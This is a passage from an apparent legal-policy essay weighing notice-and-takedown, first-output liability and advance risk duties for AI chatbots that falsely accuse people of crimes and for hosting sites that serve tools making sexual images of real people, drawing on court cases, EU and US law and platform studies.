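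The developer can still publish a corrected version, put a warning on the model's page and ask hosting sites to remove the old files. The warning should describe the tendency to invent convictions without naming Weiss. A corrected version will help only where people install it. Even then, the correction may not last, because retraining the model, or compressing it to run on a laptop as many people do, can bring back what the correction seemed to remove.

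Gagnon and colleagues propose licences that would let a developer require all users to update a model, accept new restrictions or stop using it. The developer would have to act in good faith and treat all users alike. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too, and users would get time to comply, 30 days in one example. Companies that keep track of their licences would probably obey, but someone who downloaded a model to make fake nude images of his classmates would not. The proposal also conflicts with the free software movement's principle that a developer must not be able to take back the freedom to use a program. Revoking a licence over one false claim about a baker would be excessive, but requiring businesses to install a corrected version seems reasonable.

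Open-source developers already have some responsibility under EU law when their models generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban on systems that generate such material to the AI Act, says providers should correct "observed or reported misuse". If users get around the safeguards, the corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system, taking into account release methods "such as open-source releases". Open release therefore reduces what a developer must do after a report, but the developer must still do something. A recital only guides how courts read the law, and this one does not cover false accusations, but it is a better model than a complete exemption. A developer that receives credible evidence about Weiss can at least use it when preparing the next version.

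### Sites that host other people's models

Model-hosting sites can delete files and have done so on a large scale. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified more than 34,000 downloadable model variants intended to generate images of identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times. Most were hosted on Civitai. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

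Civitai warned uploaders shortly before it deleted at least 50,000 models, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, under names such as "Test model". The reporter traced them with a list of the deleted models that included each file's hash, a code calculated from its contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a site can block exact copies without judging what the models do, but even a slight change to a file defeats the check.

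Hugging Face's response to notices has been uneven. In July 2025 journalists sent it links to models for making sexual images of celebrities, including one who looked like a teenager. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models and did not ban the main uploaders. It has also disabled at least one app, *Undress_AI*, for breaching its content policy, according to the app's Hugging Face page. Removals can also go too far. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company deleted models that imitated the Chinese president singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden.

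Model-hosting sites have a much better claim to the hosting exemption than chatbot providers, because users provide the model files and ask the site to store them. A notice may have to explain why a file is illegal, since a model that generates images of Vladimir Putin can be used for satire as well as abuse.

A site can lose the exemption if it plays an active part, for example by promoting particular files. In the eBay case, the Court of Justice refused the exemption to operators that optimise or promote their users' offers. The same limit probably applies to Feng's stricter duty for LoRA platforms. A court could impose that duty on a site that rewards and advertises infringing models, but could hardly require a neutral host to inspect every upload.

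Besides storing files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small apps, mostly written by users, that visitors can run in a browser on the company's infrastructure. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, used a language model to examine the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent showed any check on the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Of nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces, seven undressed a woman in a test picture when asked.

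The researchers also set up image-editing Spaces that returned only an error message, and received 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73 per cent were sexual, and most of those were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. The code review covered only safeguards that the Spaces' creators had written, so it would have missed any built into the models. The test of the nine models suggests that built-in safeguards were usually missing or weak.

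Hugging Face had reportedly said that it could not filter requests or scan outputs across its whole platform. In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain the obstacles. She also asked what the host, the operator of a Space and the model's developer each do to prevent misuse, and how a victim can notify the company. Six days later, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. A host could use it to decide which Spaces to disable, but not to filter individual requests.

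Hugging Face has also published a small filter that authors can add to their Spaces. *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* says the filter checks only the text of a request, not the photograph, and works mainly in English. The page showed 28 downloads in the previous month, on a platform with 1.5 million Spaces. One download can serve many users, but offering the filter as a voluntary option has evidently not led to wide use. The company could require every public image editor to use this filter or a better one.

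It is unsettled whether the hosting exemption covers an image that Hugging Face's computers generate for a visitor, because the user who wrote the Space supplied the code but nobody uploaded the image. The company does have general notice of the problem. France's High Commissioner for Childhood referred the findings to the European Commission (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*), which said in July that it was examining them (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). General notice does not end a host's protection for stored files, but for apps that run on the company's own computers and digitally undress people, it should be enough to require a check before the next visitor uploads a photograph.

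## Whether notice should be the trigger

Anna Weiss could write her letter only because a customer had shown her the accusation. Before that she was losing orders without knowing why, and a rule that begins with notice would leave her to bear those losses. Two other rules would protect her earlier. One makes the provider liable from the first false answer, as the Kiel court did. The other requires the provider to assess and reduce the risks of its service in advance, whether or not anyone complains.

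### One accusation under three rules

In the invented example from the discussion of reasonable effort, 1,000 people ask about Weiss in a year, 50 answers accuse her, and each accusing answer costs her €40. Suppose she learns of the accusation after six months, when 25 people have read it and she has lost €1,000. Suppose also that an advance duty would have led the provider to require a source for every accusation of crime from the chatbot's launch, and that this would have prevented nine out of ten of the accusing answers.

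| | Liability from the first output | Liability after notice | Advance duty to reduce risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the first harm | The provider pays the €1,000, if Weiss finds out and claims | Weiss loses €1,000 | Weiss loses €100; the safeguard prevents the rest |
| Who pays to find errors | The provider, unless it prefers to pay damages | Weiss and her customer find the error; the provider checks her complaint | The provider, and the regulator that reviews its work |
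| What the provider is led to do | Prevent errors where that is cheaper than paying for them, and avoid risky subjects | Deal with complaints quickly, but not look for errors | Test the service and document the results, perhaps without ever noticing Weiss |
| What happens to lawful speech | Accurate answers about private individuals may disappear | Accurate answers may disappear after a dishonest notice | A general safeguard may suppress accurate answers about many people |

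Making a provider liable from the first false output would not force it to investigate everyone. If its chatbot invents a conviction for one private individual in 1,000, and a year of accusations costs each victim €2,000, the provider's liability averages €2 per person. Checking each person costs €200, so the provider would rather pay the occasional claim.

The greater danger is that the provider would make the chatbot refuse all questions about private individuals. Suppose the provider earns one cent per answer, or €10 a year from the 1,000 answers about one person. If the chatbot defames more than one in 200 such people, the expected damages exceed €10 per person, and refusing costs the provider less than answering. But if each harmless answer is worth €1 to the user, refusing costs users close to €1,000 per person. The provider would pay for the harm caused by false answers but earn very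 little of the value that true answers have for users.

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) supports holding companies to what their chatbots say, but warns that the Munich ruling could be "devastating" for Google's AI Overviews. It cites tests in which the overviews were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. With more than five trillion searches a year, that comes to about 16,000 mistakes a second. That figure overstates Google's legal exposure, because not every search produces an overview and most mistakes defame nobody. Still, if only one mistake in a million were defamatory, there would be about 500,000 defamatory mistakes a year. The ruling is not final, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal.

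Some duties already apply before notice, but they fit Weiss's case loosely. The Commission's case against X concerns the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. One false accusation against a baker is hardly a systemic risk, though a general tendency to invent convictions could be. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer has to do more risk analysis and testing. That threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, not how often the model defames people.

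Britain's Online Safety Act would help her even less, because its duties on illegal content concern criminal offences, and defamation in England is only a civil wrong.

None of these laws is designed to compensate Weiss. A regulator can fine the provider, but she does not receive the money. Article 54 of the DSA lets users of a service claim compensation for harm caused by a breach, but Weiss may never have used the chatbot. An advance duty may therefore prevent more harm than either kind of liability but leave the people who are still harmed without compensation.

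### What a complaint adds

The best argument for notice is that the victim knows things the provider does not. Weiss knows whether a court has convicted her. To find that out, the provider would need access to criminal records, and to do it for everyone, it would have to build a file on every private individual its users might mention. Protecting reputations this way would seriously intrude on people's privacy. With a notice, the provider only has to examine one claim about one person, who has chosen to send the evidence.

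Requiring notice also directs providers' effort to errors that matter to somebody. A chatbot may give the wrong opening year for thousands of bakeries without any of the owners minding.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, proposed a rule of this kind in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output*. Zhang describes it as a "notice-and-blocking" regime for false and defamatory claims. Once someone reports a specific falsehood, the company must keep its model from repeating it. If the company does nothing, the victim can use the notice in court to argue that the company acted negligently or knew the claim was false.

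Volokh's proposal builds on American defamation law, where a complaint matters more for some victims than for others. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. For a celebrity, a prior complaint may be the only practical way to show that anyone at the company knew the statement was false. A private person such as Weiss can usually succeed by proving negligence, so she could argue that the company was careless even before she complained.

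Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what others post, probably does not change this. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss why it does not protect AI-generated content. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) are more cautious and think protection depends on how the system works. A service that only quotes web pages presumably has a better claim to immunity than one that writes its own sentences. Henderson et al. oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward specific investments in safer design.

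### Prior complaints in American courts

In Walters v. OpenAI, a man sued over false statements about him in a summary that ChatGPT wrote for somebody else. He argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. It found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular output would probably be false, and also relied on OpenAI's warnings to users. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) recounts this reasoning and explains why a claimant who had complained beforehand might do better.

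That claimant is Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. In December 2023 he posted on X that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist, and he tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, according to his complaint, and he is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October.

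Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. The ruling does not find Google liable, because at this stage in Delaware a claimant only has to show that success is possible. The judge had not seen the letters but accepted that they might have identified the same 22 statements. This was generous to Starbuck, since all the statements are dated after the letters and their accusations range from sexual assault to shooting a man in the leg. Google could not have learned about one of these accusations from a letter about the other. However, the claim that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 appears in the list four times, with dates between 15 and 27 August. If the letters mentioned that claim, it kept recurring after Google had been specifically warned about it.

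Even then, Starbuck would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the output acted with actual malice. Google objected that its lawyers are not the engineers responsible for the output. The judge left the point for later, noting that running such a system is a team effort. A notice rule should settle whose knowledge counts, because a victim cannot know which engineer maintains the filter. Actual malice is also a poor test of a duty of care, because a company that installed a bad filter and never checked it may have been careless without being reckless.

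Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statements that Google had deliberately biased it against him and that it had told falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls the bias theory "sensational". The letters are much better evidence, because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record can just as easily invent an admission about Google. Starbuck had also sued Meta over a chatbot that placed him at the riot, but Claims Journal (2026) reports that he later dropped the case.

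James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois depends even more on notice. Keene, an author and television producer, says that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole, and later as having murdered three women. He complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June. According to his court complaint, Google apologised privately for an error by its AI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and that Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. In it, he alleges that an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after he first complained.

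If that is true, it is the clearest of these examples of a provider failing to stop a specific falsehood from returning. Other statements in the amended complaint are less clear, such as one calling Keene a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He denies having been a kingpin, but whether someone was important enough in the drug trade to be called one is partly a matter of judgement. Google could not have settled that from his complaint about the life sentence.

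Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may be able to win without relying on a prior complaint to Google. Its *Summons* (2025), which includes the legal complaint, says that Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. One overview dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third implied that the company had settled. Google cited the attorney general's announcement, which listed ten parties and did not mention Wolf River. Checking the overviews against that page would have exposed the error before anyone complained.

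The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of financial loss. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. The outcome could show whether an American company has to check its AI's claims before it receives a complaint, whereas Starbuck's and Keene's cases mainly concern what a company must do after receiving one.

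### Harm that nobody reports

The main argument against using notice as the trigger is that it comes too late, and for some people never comes. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and that former customers then explained what they had read on Google. A job applicant has no contract to cancel, so if an employer reads about an invented conviction, the applicant may never hear back or learn why.

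The length of the delay depends on how often readers speak up. If a share q of the people who read the accusation tell Weiss about it, then on average 1/q people will have read it by the time she finds out. At €40 each, her expected loss before she can write is

€40 / q.

If one reader in five tells her about the accusation, she loses about €200. If only one in 50 does, she loses about €2,000, as much as it costs her in a whole year. Notice is a reasonable trigger for public posts that friends are likely to see and mention, but a much worse one for private answers.

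Supporters of notice can reply that a victim who never learns of the accusation cannot sue under any rule. Liability from the first output would let Weiss recover her earlier losses once she found out, but it would help the job applicant only if the threat of other people's claims had already made the provider more careful. An advance duty protects the applicant more directly. A provider could also shorten the delay by offering a free page, open to people without an account, that runs typical questions about a person 100 times and shows them the results. If 5 per cent of answers accuse Weiss, 100 runs would miss the accusation less than 1 per cent of the time. The page would have to verify who is asking, because otherwise people could use it to gather gossip about their neighbours.

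The first harm is harder to justify. It seems unfair that Weiss should bear the loss caused by errors in a product she does not use. The provider could reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular falsehood. That is a good answer to a claim that it lied about her, but a weaker answer to the question of who should bear the loss. The provider chose to offer the service, earns money from it and can spread the losses across millions of users.

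Notice also favours people with money, time and an audience. Starbuck received a reply on the day he tagged Google's chief executive, and Wolf River's own general counsel signed its summons. Weiss has neither a large following nor a legal department. But these resources seem to secure attention more reliably than a correction, since Starbuck and Keene both allege that the falsehoods continued. A simple form, a fixed deadline and a duty to explain refusals would reduce this advantage. Liability without notice would not remove it, because suing costs far more than writing a letter. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh's running list of American cases, had counted only nine such suits when it recorded the two latest, so evidently very few of the people whom chatbots describe falsely go to court.

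Finally, a provider that becomes liable only once it knows of a problem has a reason not to look for problems. In Walters, for example, OpenAI benefited from the lack of evidence that anyone there knew of the problem. Protecting voluntary testing removes part of this disincentive but gives providers no positive reason to test. A duty to test would give them one, so supporters of notice need to adopt that part of the advance rule.

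### Whether takedown suits chatbots at all

Zhang, by contrast, argues that even a duty to respond to complaints would go too far, because a rule that works for copyright would suffer "transplant rejection" when applied to chatbots. He says copyright takedown depends on three conditions: the infringement is public, the evidence is fairly objective, and removal is affordable. However, private answers can still do harm, as Weiss's lost orders show. Zhang argues more broadly that competition will correct many errors, because users can compare chatbots with each other and with newspapers, websites and search engines, and companies whose products mislead people will lose customers.

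This is plausible for a question such as who won an election, since many sources cover it and many people care about the answer. It is much less plausible for Weiss, because newspapers don't report when a baker has not committed fraud. Even when correct information arrives, it may not repair the damage. Wolf River alleges that its chief executive assured a worried customer that the claims were false, and that the customer cancelled a $150,000 contract anyway. The court has not yet tested that allegation, but the customer's caution would be understandable.

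The point about clear evidence holds for some complaints. Two of the suits on Volokh's list allege that an AI mischaracterised real events, which can be as hard to judge as a dispute about parody in copyright. But whether the attorney general has sued Wolf River is a matter of public record, so it is easier to establish than many copyright claims. Removal is also affordable if the provider filters the claim instead of retraining the model.

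Zhang does not want chatbot companies to be immune. He favours transparency rules and audits, and would have courts decide individual cases by confirming tangible harm and then applying Learned Hand's formula. Weiss's letter would count heavily in her favour under that formula. This narrows the disagreement. Zhang objects to a compulsory complaints system for every kind of problematic answer, and his objection is persuasive for answers that users merely find biased or offensive, but it gives little reason to let a provider ignore proof that it is accusing someone of a crime.

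### Combining the rules

A combined rule would allow an injunction without notice but limit damages to harm that occurs after notice. Weiss could then have the accusation stopped without first proving that the provider had neglected a duty, but she would bear the initial €1,000 loss. German law is already close to this when a court treats the provider as a direct interferer, except that German courts can also award damages for earlier harm if the provider was negligent.

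Allowing claims without prior notice would be less harsh on providers than it sounds. Under section 93 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, a claimant who sues without giving the defendant a chance to settle generally has to pay the costs if the defendant concedes at once. Victims therefore have good reason to write first, even when the law does not require it. The remaining burden is that a provider might have to sign a penalty-backed undertaking over an error it had already corrected. A court could reduce that burden by treating a prompt correction, with test results, as enough to remove the risk of repetition after a first complaint, though German courts do not do this now.

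This combination suits cases in which the provider can verify the error from its own material and correct it at little expense. If the provider omitted a source check that would have caught the accusation, there is a good argument for damages from the first output too. Those damages would be for failing to take a precaution, so they would not depend on whether the provider could have foreseen Weiss's particular case. The combination would be harder to adopt in the United States, where courts have traditionally been reluctant to prohibit speech by injunction, so a similar rule there would have to work mainly through damages.

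Another combination imposes advance duties for the most severe classes of output and notice-triggered duties for disputed facts. Sexualised images of real people without their consent belong in the first group, because the provider can recognise the danger from the request alone. Minnesota has banned technology for making them. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the ban and found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favoured the state. Keene's objection to the word "kingpin" belongs in the second group, because Google cannot assess it properly without hearing from him.

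Where an output belongs depends as much on whether the provider can detect the problem from the request, the answer and the sources it already has as on how severe the problem is. A false accusation of murder is very serious, but the provider may be unable to recognise it if a newspaper has made the same mistake. For accusations of crime, the provider should therefore check in advance that a source supports the accusation and concerns the right person, which would have caught the overviews about Wolf River and the Munich publishers. If a source supports the accusation but is wrong, the provider should have to act once the victim explains why.

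Several facts could change this division, and providers are in the best position to collect them. If tests showed that source checks stop nearly all invented accusations and block few accurate answers, it would be hard to excuse a provider that waited for notice before using them. If the checks blocked a large share of accurate reporting on crime, notice would be the better trigger even for serious accusations. A survey of people whom a chatbot had falsely accused could show how many found out. If only one in 50 did, a rule that relied on notice from the accused would leave the other 49 without a remedy.
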